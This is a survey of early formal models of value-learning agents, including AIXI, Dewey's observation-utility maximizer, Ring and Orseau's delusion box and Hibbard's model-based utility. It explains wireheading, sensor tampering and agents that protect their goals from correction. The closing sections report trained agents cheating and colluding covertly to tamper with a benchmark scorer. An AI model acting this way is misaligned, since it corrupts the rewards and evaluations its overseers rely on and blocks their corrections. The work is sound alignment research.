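# Early formal models of value-learning agents, 2011 to 2016

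## Background: how an agent is given a goal

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a machine works out from evidence what it should aim for, instead of starting with a finished goal. Between 2011 and 2016, a small group of researchers wrote the first formal models of such machines, mostly in short conference and workshop papers. Many of the models describe idealized agents that could not run on a real computer. They are useful because they specify exactly what the agent scores and how it chooses, so a reader can work out what it would do, including things its designer never wanted.

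The vocabulary comes from decision theory and from AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

### Agents, histories and expected utility

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. For a greenhouse controller, opening the vent is an action, and a thermometer reading of 21 degrees is an observation.

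*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) writes $y_k$ for the action in cycle $k$ and $x_k$ for the observation that follows it. The interaction history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. After two cycles it is $y_1x_1y_2x_2$, which for the greenhouse might be "shut, 24 degrees, open, 21 degrees". The history before cycle $k$ is shortened to $yx_{<k}$, and the complete history of an agent that runs for $m$ cycles to $yx_{\le m}$. Many other papers use $a$ for actions and $o$ for observations, with the same meaning.

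A utility function assigns each possible outcome or history a number for how good it is. Since an agent rarely knows what will follow from an action, it uses expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the grower values a thriving crop at 10, an ordinary one at 7 and a damaged one at 2. Opening the vent makes the crop thrive if the air outside is cool and damages it if the air is hot, while keeping it shut yields an ordinary crop either way. If the controller thinks cool and hot air are equally likely, opening the vent has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Keeping it shut has an expected utility of 7, so the controller keeps it shut.

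Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change such probabilities. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

A hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the evidence likely. Suppose the controller opens the vent for a minute as a test, and the temperature falls. A fall has probability 0.9 if the air outside is cool and 0.3 if it is hot. The probability of cool air therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Opening now has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, more than the alternative's 7, so the controller opens the vent. The evidence changed the decision but not the utility function. In 2011, agents normally learned about the world while their goals stayed fixed.

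### AIXI

Hutter's agent uses reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which part of each observation is a number, the reward $r_k$, and the agent tries to collect as much total reward as possible. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations, and it gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting, which Hutter took from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, is a mathematical version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations. As observations arrive, AIXI discards every program whose output doesn't match them. If only two programs survived, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter would have four times the weight, and AIXI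 would assign them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI then considers everything that could happen up to the end of its life and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Dewey compresses this into one line:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k).$$

The sum runs over every possible future, meaning every sequence of observations and later actions from cycle $k$ to the end. The bracket adds up the rewards in each future, and $P$ is the probability of that future given the history so far and the action under consideration. The "arg max" picks the action that makes the whole sum largest.

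Suppose two cycles remain and each reward is 0 or 1. If it opens the vent, the controller assigns probability 0.6 to rewards of 1 and 1, 0.2 to rewards of 1 and 0, and 0.2 to rewards of 0 and 0. The expected total reward is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.4. If shutting the vent is certain to bring a total reward of 1, the controller opens the vent because 1.4 is greater. The crops matter to this choice only insofar as they affect the rewards.

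Hutter's original formula alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over observations through the last cycle, which assumes that the agent will still be there and still choosing well. Dewey was interested in what he called agent implementations, physical machines that the world can damage or alter. His formula instead treats the agent's later actions as events to predict, an idea he credits to Peter de Blanc, another of the early authors. Such an agent can predict what will happen if someone rewires it next week.

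### Why AIXI is a definition and not a program

AIXI cannot be computed, because it has to evaluate every possible program and no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce their next output. Hutter's 2003 article also describes a cut-down version that is computable and does at least as well as any agent with a program of length $l$ and computing time $t$ per cycle. This version needs time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and for 100-bit programs $2^l$ exceeds $10^{30}$.

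Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" because it is only limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer and eventually come as close as one likes to the right one, without ever signaling that it has done so. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI with an endless, discounted future is not even limit computable under its usual definition. One obstacle is that no such program can reliably tell whether two actions are exactly tied for best. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, they proved only that AIXI is not computable, which leaves open whether it is limit computable. An agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best is limit computable, even with an endless future, if the value of a policy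 is defined slightly differently.

Small approximations of AIXI exist. Hutter's 2012 survey describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence and describes scalable practical algorithms as elusive.

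AIXI cannot be implemented as a program, but it is still useful for studying goals. When a machine does something unwelcome, the cause may be a bad goal or a poor search for ways to reach it. AIXI searches perfectly, so any fault in its behaviour must come from the goal, the starting assumptions or a lack of evidence. Orseau and Ring (2011) make a related case in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, arguing that incomputable agents help in discussing theoretical limits because only they can guarantee the optimal strategy. However, a result about AIXI may not apply to a machine with bounded time and memory, which may never find that strategy.

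### Writing the goal down or sending rewards

Hutter defined utility in AIXI as the sum of future rewards. The 2011 papers separated utility from reward. Orseau and Ring described a reinforcement learner's utility as an unfiltered copy of a signal from the environment, whereas the utility function of their "goal-seeking agent" is part of the agent itself, can be arbitrarily complicated, and needs no special signal. In the greenhouse, the grower could reward a reinforcement learner by pressing a button whenever the plants look well, or could give a goal-seeking agent a formula that turns the record of temperatures and camera images into a score.

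The formula is hard to write because it must specify in advance everything the designer cares about, using only the agent's observations. According to Dewey, a proper utility function must allow for unreliable sensors and infer distant events from local readings. It must also distinguish any two outcomes that people value differently and give them utilities in proportion. A formula that counts red pixels as ripe tomatoes will count a red bucket as ripe tomatoes too. If the grower forgets to include the water bill, the controller will ignore the cost of water. A very capable agent will pursue the goal in its formula effectively even if the formula is wrong.

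Using rewards requires much less of the designer at the start. The designer only has to recognize a good result when it comes, and Hutter thought that even rather crude teachers would be adequate if their rewards tended to favor the right behavior. The difficulty comes later, because the agent's final goal is the reward itself. The designer must arrange the world so that rewards come only when people get what they wanted, and must keep it that way. Any other route to the reward also counts as success, including wireheading, which means tampering with the source of the reward. Hutter noted part of this problem in 2003, writing that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers. He regarded this as a general consequence of successful AI, not as a flaw in AIXI. Dewey drew the harsher conclusion that a reward-driven agent becomes more difficult to use as it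 becomes more intelligent, because it gets better at finding ways around the designer's arrangement.

People who worried about advanced AI quickly adopted the distinction. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which cites both Dewey and Ring and Orseau, sets reward maximizers aside at the outset and treats an advanced AI's goals as a utility function over states of affairs. This avoids the problem with rewards, but someone still has to write the function.

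Dewey's paper ends by quoting a remark in Hutter's article that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. AIXI deals thoroughly with the unknown environment through its weighted list of programs, but for the utility function it relies on whoever sends the rewards. Dewey proposed treating the unknown goal much as AIXI treats the unknown environment, using probabilities and evidence.

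### Who took up the question

The motive for these models came from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky later quoted at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Dewey opens with Good's theory and adds that, after such an event, how well human values fare would depend on the machines' goals. The mathematics holds even if Good was wrong, because a reward maximizer has the same goal whether or not it can improve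 itself. If Good was right, the consequences of getting that goal wrong would be more serious.

Dewey and de Blanc belonged to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a California non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. People around it had for years been discussing how to give a machine human values. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning* page, most of the earlier proposals date from about 2004–2010, and Dewey suggested value learning in 2011.

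Dewey presented his six-page paper in August 2011 at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence. The proceedings open with two longer papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who had begun, independently of Dewey, to ask what AIXI would do if it could change its own code or inputs.

Later contributions came from three universities. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks until it closed in 2024. Hutter had moved to the Australian National University, where Tom Everitt was his doctoral student. At Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell came to the problem from robotics and mainstream machine learning, and they included a human in the model from the start.

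The main papers, in order of date:

- **2011:** Peter de Blanc, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, on carrying a goal over to a new model of the world.
- **2011:** Daniel Dewey, *Learning What to Value*, on agents that hold many candidate utility functions.
- **2011:** Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, on agents that can rewrite their own observations.
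- **2012:** Bill Hibbard, *Model-based Utility Functions*, on scoring the state of a learned world model.
- **2015:** Stuart Armstrong, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, on agents that manipulate the process by which they acquire values.
- **2015:** Nate Soares, *The Value Learning Problem*, on learning goals from labelled examples.
- **2016:** Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, on reward as evidence about an unknown utility function.
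- **2016:** Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on a robot that shares a goal with a human and has to learn what it is.

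## Reward maximizers against agents that score whole histories

### Reward as the final goal

A reinforcement learner's final goal is reward, so it pursues its designer's goals at most as a means to reward. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can define only agents of this kind, and he expected advanced ones to often work at cross-purposes with people.

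The two goals lead to the same behavior only while the agent has no better way of getting reward. Suppose that tending the plants will certainly earn the greenhouse controller a total reward of 7. Tampering with the grower's button would earn 10 if it works, and 0 if the grower notices and shuts the controller off. A controller with a 50% chance of success expects 5 from tampering, so it tends the plants. A more capable controller, with an 80% chance, expects 8 and tampers. Both have the same goal. The first behaves well only because it is less capable, so the grower would be wrong to take its behavior as a sign of good aims. Punishing attempts at tampering doesn't change the structure of the problem, because the punishment arrives through the same reward channel and deters only an agent that expects to receive it.

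This behavior is called wireheading, a word that Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces to rats that neglected eating so they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers. According to LessWrong's page on the *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued before Dewey's paper that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

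### Putting a utility function where the rewards stood

Dewey's replacement, the observation-utility maximizer, keeps AIXI's method of predicting and choosing. It changes one term. Where AIXI's formula adds up rewards, the new formula applies a fixed utility function $U$ to the complete interaction history:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} U(yx_{\le m})\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k).$$

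The agent now scores each future with the function it has when it chooses. Suppose the controller's $U$ gives 7 to a history in which the plants do well and 1 to a history in which the controller takes over the button and the plants wilt. Tampering then scores 1 even if it is certain to succeed. The calculation doesn't treat the button specially, so the controller gains nothing by taking it over.

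Dewey considered three other ways such an agent might cheat. One is to rewrite $U$. The controller could replace its utility function with one that gives 10 to every history, and it would then have no reason to open a vent again. But it has to evaluate the replacement with its current function, which gives a low score to a future full of neglected plants, so it leaves $U$ alone. Dewey allowed one exception, a utility function that directly values futures in which the agent alters itself.

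Falsifying memories fails for a similar reason. The formula scores the sequence of actions and observations that the agent predicts will occur, and editing the stored record does not change the sequence itself. It only makes the controller base its later choices on false information, and those choices will probably turn out worse by its current $U$.

Fooling the sensors is a harder case, because observations are part of the history. If the controller tapes a photograph of healthy plants in front of its camera, the history will contain images of healthy plants. Dewey's answer was that a properly designed $U$ would discount evidence that the agent had tampered with. The history also contains the agent's actions, including taping up the photograph. Suppose a thriving crop is worth 10 and a dead one 0, and images from an unobstructed camera would support a 70% probability that the crop is thriving,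 for a utility of 7. Once the photograph is up, the images carry no information about the plants. If neglected plants have a 20% chance of thriving, a $U$ that takes account of the photograph gives the history a score of 2, while a $U$ that merely counts green pixels gives it 10.

The agent's behavior therefore depends on whether $U$ is "properly designed". The formula allows either the pixel counter or the careful function as $U$, and an agent with the pixel counter will use the photograph. To rule that out, the designer has to specify in advance which actions spoil which observations, including forms of tampering that nobody has thought of yet. The specification must also avoid counting harmless actions as tampering. If $U$ treats every contact with the camera as tampering, the controller will never clean the lens.

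The argument about rewriting $U$ also implies that an agent will protect a bad utility function for the same reason it protects a good one. Hibbard cites an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that artificial agents will try to preserve their utility functions and keep other agents from corrupting them. A grower who tried to correct the pixel-counting mistake would be corrupting the utility function by the agent's current standard. A reinforcement learner is at least open to a change in what earns reward, as long as people control the button.

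### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau put the problem of fooled sensors into mathematics at the same conference. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box that sits between it and the agent. The box stands for any mechanism through which an agent can change its own inputs. In each step the agent's action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the inner environment, and $d_t$ is a program for the box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

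$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau then asked which kinds of agent would reprogram it.

For a reinforcement learner the calculation is short. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, let $P$ be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. If the agent programs the box to show a constant reward of 1, it expects at least $P \cdot 1$, even counting nothing for the case in which no box exists. If it acts honestly, it expects at most $P\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1$, which generously assumes perfect reward in any world without a box. Deluding itself is certainly better once

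$$P > 1 - P(1-\bar r), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the honest average is 0.6, the threshold is 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. At a probability of 0.5, deluding is worth at least 0.5 and honesty could be worth as much as 0.8, so the inequality doesn't determine which the agent chooses. At 0.8, deluding is worth at least 0.8 and honesty at most 0.68, so the agent uses the box.

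A higher reward for honest work raises the threshold, to about 0.91 when the average reward is 0.9. But the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work already earns the maximum, and Hibbard points out that an agent that explores can become arbitrarily confident that the box exists. The threshold is also an upper limit, and the agent may switch at a much lower probability. If honest work earns 0.6 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt at delusion earns nothing, the agent switches once the probability exceeds 0.6. If a failed attempt loses no reward compared with honest work, any probability above zero is enough.

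Ring and Orseau presented their results as "statements" with "arguments", and Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. But the results don't depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting programs, so giving the agent different starting assumptions about the world doesn't avoid them.

The case closest to Dewey's proposal is their goal-seeking agent. Its built-in function gives 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the value of success halves with every step of delay. Suppose the goal is a camera image of a ripe tomato. Growing the tomato takes ten steps, and faking the image with the box takes one. The agent will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds $2^{1-10}$, which is 1 in 512. Moving the goal inside the agent does not help here, and the incentive to use the box is stronger than in the reward example because growing the tomato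 is slow.

Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't quite refute Dewey, because their utility function takes only observations as input, while Dewey's $U$ takes actions as well. In their model the program for the box is part of the action, so a utility function over whole histories could in principle detect the program and assign no utility to what follows. But the designer would have to know which part of an action controls the box, which Ring and Orseau's agent itself has to discover by exploring. Hibbard responded by defining utility on a learned model of the world, using both actions and observations.

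Ring and Orseau also compared two other agents. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each input it predicts correctly, programs the box to produce monotonous input. A knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and it avoids constant use of the box because observations it has written itself give it no information about that environment. Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence. Hibbard thought it too specialized, since he wanted a way to avoid self-delusion in agents built for many different human purposes. For example, a controller that gains utility only from knowledge might score dying tomatoes as highly as healthy ones if both were equally informative.

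In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau argue against the idea that a self-deluded machine is harmless. In this part, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can be only the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show zero. The original program has the box show a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives, and its utility is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive. Because reward is only one entry in the observation, the agent can falsify it and still read the rest accurately. A goal-seeking or prediction-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves, which leaves it less able to detect danger. Ring and Orseau suggested that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, for example by hiding,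 eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box.

### The 2011 dispute over the draft

Dewey circulated a longer draft in the spring of 2011, and within days readers were arguing online over whether he had changed anything. In the draft, he called the new design an "O-maximizer". It assigned a utility $U(r)$ to each possible outcome $r$ of the agent's whole interaction with the world, and scored a history by the expected utility of the outcomes it might have led to, $\sum_r U(r)\,P(r \mid yx_{\le m})$.

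Hibbard proposed a direct translation. Set every reward before the last cycle to zero, and let the final reward equal that average:

$$r_i = 0 \;\text{ for } i<m, \qquad r_m = \sum_r U(r)\,P(r \mid yx_{\le m}).$$

One objection is that rewards could be defined so that each history's total reward equals its utility. A reward maximizer and an O-maximizer would then choose the same actions, and Dewey's case against reward maximizers would also count against O-maximizers. Dewey replied that a reward is part of an observation and comes from the environment, so a designer can't declare it equal to a mathematical expression and still call the agent a reward maximizer.

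Curt Welch made the same point from an engineering perspective in a Usenet thread, also titled *Learning What to Value*, that Tim Tyler (2011) had opened. He argued that any real O-maximizer must contain hardware that calculates the expected value, so it can be seen as two machines, one that calculates a number and another that picks actions to make the number large. Because the agent can physically modify this hardware, Welch thought it made no difference whether the hardware counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. Dewey answered that an O-maximizer acts to bring about futures that its present utility function scores highly, not futures in which it will calculate a high utility.

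Suppose a separate module computes $U$ and sends the result down a wire to the part of the controller that chooses actions. Tending the plants puts a 7 on the wire. Cutting into the wire would put a 10 on it, though $U$ gives that history only 1. If the choosing part aims for a high number on the wire at the end, it cuts in. If it uses the module now to compare the two futures, it gets 7 and 1 and tends the plants. Hibbard's equation holds for both machines until one of them can reach the wire. Dewey was right about the agent his formula defines, but Welch's objection still applies to a machine that someone has built, because the formula doesn't guarantee that the choosing part works as Dewey intended.

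Tyler took a position between the two. He agreed that such systems would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care, but he thought the location of the critic mattered. A designer who puts the critic inside the agent can specify the goal directly, whereas an agent with an outside critic has to work out the goal from the rewards. Suppose an agent has seen situation A twice, and got a reward of 1 for action D and 3 for action E. A reward maximizer will probably choose E next time, but a utility function can call for D regardless of that record. Welch was not persuaded, since the designer also sets the rewards and could have given E a smaller one. Tyler worried more about counterfeit utility, the problem of how to tell a system to maximize temperature rather than some proxy or perception of it. This is the same problem as in the photograph example, with a thermometer instead,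 and Dewey's replies about rewriting $U$ do not address it.

The draft also contained a proof that any agent can be written as an O-maximizer. Let $A$ be a rule that picks an action for each history, $y_k = A(yx_{<k})$. Define $U$ to be 1 if every action in the history is the one that $A$ would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An O-maximizer with this $U$ gets the highest possible score by doing what $A$ does at every step. For example, a thermostat that opens a vent above 25 degrees and shuts it otherwise maximizes a utility function that is 1 for histories in which the vent always followed that rule and 0 for all others.

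Dewey had tried to show that advanced reward maximizers share a characteristic pattern of bad behavior, and he would have liked to identify a pattern for observation-utility maximizers (O-maximizers) too. He used the proof to explain why he couldn't. Every agent is an O-maximizer, including one that only tapes photographs over its camera, so we can't predict what an O-maximizer will do until someone specifies $U$. The class includes agents that avoid wireheading, if any agents can, but being an O-maximizer doesn't guarantee that a machine will avoid it.

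The proof doesn't help the designer find a good $U$. The designer must already know what $A$ does in every situation, and $U$ is just a copy of $A$ with a score attached. Critics objected that the resulting agent only pretends to maximize, because it runs $A$, labels the answer "1" and acts on it. Defenders replied that it does assign utilities to its options and take the best one, which is all the definition requires. Both descriptions are accurate. The construction shows that any behavior can be expressed in the utility format, but not whether this is a natural or useful way to describe a particular machine.

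Welch added that the same method works for rewards. If a good enough learner gets a reward of 1 for each action that matches $A$ and 0 for each that doesn't, it will come to act like $A$. This holds as long as only matching actions are rewarded. An agent that finds another way to get the reward has no further reason to match $A$, and Dewey's complaint was about this case.

The conference accepted the paper, but Dewey had to cut four pages, and the published version omits the proof. Dewey later reported that most people he spoke to there had understood the basic argument about reinforcement learners, but almost none thought the problem was urgent or that anyone could solve it.

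### Do trained systems pursue reward?

All of this assumes that a reinforcement learner tries to maximize reward. AIXI does so by definition, but most systems now trained with reinforcement learning work differently. A training algorithm adjusts a neural network so that behavior that earned reward becomes more likely. The trained network chooses the actions, and it may never represent reward.

The AI researcher Alex Turner based an influential objection on this difference. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that have just been running, which are about trash, cans and arm movements. If the robot later learns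 what the button does, it will already have a settled tendency to put trash away, and pressing the button for itself would train that tendency out of it. Turner concluded that the robot would leave the button alone. This is close to Dewey's argument that an agent will not rewrite its utility function, but applied to a system that Dewey would have counted among the reward maximizers.

Turner argued that training need not produce agents that seek reward just because it selects for high reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that aim at it. Training also selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favors seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

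Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thought these theorems had little bearing on real systems because they assume that the learner tries everything, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. AIXI doesn't need to try everything, since it can work out the value of tampering without having done it. Turner conceded that AIXI would wirehead, but he denied that AIXI is the limit that real trained systems approach.

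The argument is weaker for systems that begin as language models, which Turner noted at the time he had not analyzed. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before its reinforcement learning starts, so that later training can strengthen computations about reward. Turner later accepted this and raised his estimate of the chance that such systems come to seek reward, but he still predicted that ordinary training alone would not turn them into reward optimizers. He also distinguished between finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and pursuing the reward signal itself. People often call both "reward hacking", but he said the evidence up to then was almost entirely of unintended solutions.

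Others have defended a conditional version of the older picture. The essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* draws on an earlier paper by the same author, which derives a catastrophe from six assumptions about an advanced agent that plans far ahead in an unknown environment. Finding out whether trained networks satisfy assumptions of that kind requires evidence about the networks, which the 2011 formulas don't provide.

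Recent evidence makes the question harder to dismiss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI-assisted review of the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 had detected many cases of the model cheating. A year later, METR helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, reports that the reason agents gave most often in their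 reasoning was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it or tamper with it.

These agents were much nearer to Dewey's reward maximizer than a program with the test answers written into it, because they treated the grading process as an object in the world, studied it and tried to change its output. However, a benchmark score is not the same as the reward in training, and Turner's definition requires a reliable preference for reward across many clear choices, which a single incident can't establish. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their own runs, to gather information about the scorer for the others. A reinforcement learner in Dewey's 2011 model cares only about the reward that it will itself observe, so it would have had no reason to do this.

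## Scoring the state of a learned world model

Dewey addressed the problem of the photograph over the camera with a utility function that discounts spoiled evidence, but the designer had to specify in advance which actions spoil which evidence. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the agent could learn this. A controller that builds a model of the greenhouse will learn that the images stop varying with the plants once something covers the lens. If its utility function scores the plants in the model, the controller gains nothing by covering the lens. Hibbard called such utility functions model-based.

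He reached the idea by introspection. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged them reasonably happy. Watching a movie would give him false observations without changing what he believed about the dogs.

### Two steps

The first step picks a model. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, while Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one. His programs can make random choices, so a program $q$ gives a history $h$ some probability $P(h \mid q)$. With the same starting weights as AIXI, $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$ for a program of $|q|$ bits, the agent's model is

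$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight, so the agent chooses it. If the same pattern comes up thirty times in a row, the agent switches to the first program, because its advantage in fit, (0.128/0.125)³⁰ ≈ 2.04, now exceeds the coin program's factor of 2.

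The second step scores the chosen model, $q_0$. The model has internal states, such as whether the crop is thriving, that the agent may be unable to observe. A function $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ scores a history together with a sequence $z$ of internal states, and the agent averages over the sequences that could lie behind its history:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

In the photograph example, this average matches the low score that a careful version of Dewey's function gave, but the designer no longer has to write a rule about photographs.

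Both steps start from the history, so $u$ is still a function of the history, and the agent is formally an observation-utility maximizer. Hibbard contributed a method for constructing $u$. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) later extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories, which they say covers Hibbard's proposal. They also proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function in this class.

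The agent starts without a model, so Hibbard gave it a training utility function that makes it explore. After $M$ steps, it switches to the model-based utility function.

### An environment where delusion does not pay

Hibbard tested the idea on two small invented environments. The simpler one has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. Together, $r$ and $v$ act as a counter that cycles through four settings. The environment redraws $s$ at random once per cycle and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

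The agent sees one variable, $o$, and controls three switches, $a$, $b$ and $c$. While $b$ is off, $o$ shows $s$. When the agent turns $b$ on, $o$ shows the agent's setting of $c$, so $b$ and $c$ form a delusion box. The utility function gives 1 if the agent's previous setting of $a$ equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise, so the agent gains utility by correctly predicting that variable's next value.

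During training, the agent can turn $b$ on for a step or two, overwrite $o$, and turn $b$ off again. Each time, $o$ goes back to its earlier value. Something other than $o$ must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for $s$. When training ends, the phrase in the utility function is linked to this variable.

An agent that keeps watching can predict $s$ on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average utility of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it always has to guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. An agent that scored $o$ itself would do the opposite, since it could set $c$ to match its own bet and get 1 every time. (Hibbard's 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current value before it bets. In his general framework the agent acts first, which makes two steps in four a guess and lowers the average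 to 0.75. That is still better than 0.5.)

The calculation only rules out leaving the box on permanently. Since $s$ changes at most once in four steps, the agent needs to look only once per cycle and could delude itself the rest of the time without doing any worse.

Hibbard's other environment closes this gap. At each step, $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, $v$ copies the previous value of $r$, and the new $s$ is true if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was true. The environment flips this new $s$ 1% of the time. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ unless it uses the box, and it gets 1 for matching $r$, which it never sees. Hibbard's proof doesn't give figures for how much delusion lowers the agent's score, but they are easy to calculate. An agent that watches is always right, because $r$ is the $s$ it saw a step earlier. If it uses the box for a single step, it has to predict the $s$ it missed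 and is right 99% of the time, so it loses 0.01 on average. Longer delusion lowers the score more, because the errors build up and the agent's predictions approach chance.

The difference comes from how often unpredictable events occur. Hibbard acknowledged that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. Such an agent has no motive to use or avoid the box.

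### What the designer still has to supply

One limitation Hibbard listed is that he argued from examples and proved nothing about a broad class of agents. A second limitation is that the designer must write the utility function before the model exists, so the function can only contain a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy". The agent must later find something in its model that fits the description, and there may be no match or several. Hibbard thought designers would know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions, but he conceded that the method fails in an environment they know nothing about. The year before, de Blanc had raised the separate problem of how an agent could find a goal's objects in a new model.

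The model may also be wrong. If the random flips of $s$ happened to coincide with the agent's use of switch $a$, the agent could conclude that $a$ causes them. The most probable program is also hard to find. Hibbard at first knew of no algorithm for finding it, but he soon found one for programs with finite memory. There is always a program that lists the observed history, so the algorithm can ignore any program too long to be more probable than that one. This leaves a finite, though usually enormous, number to check.

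Even a correct model doesn't guarantee a good goal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, divide each state $s$ into an inner state $\check{s}$, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion $d_s$, a rule that turns the true reward into the one the agent sees. If utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion drops out of the expected utility of an action $a$:

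$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\,u(\check{s}),$$

where $B$ is the agent's probability for each outcome. The agent then has no incentive to delude itself. But the delusion is part of the state too, and a utility function can refer to it. Everitt and Hutter's example is $u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s) = d_s(u'(s))$, where $u'$ generates the true reward. If the true reward is 0.7 and the agent installs a delusion that always shows 1, its utility rises from 0.7 to 1. This function scores states of the world and still endorses delusion.

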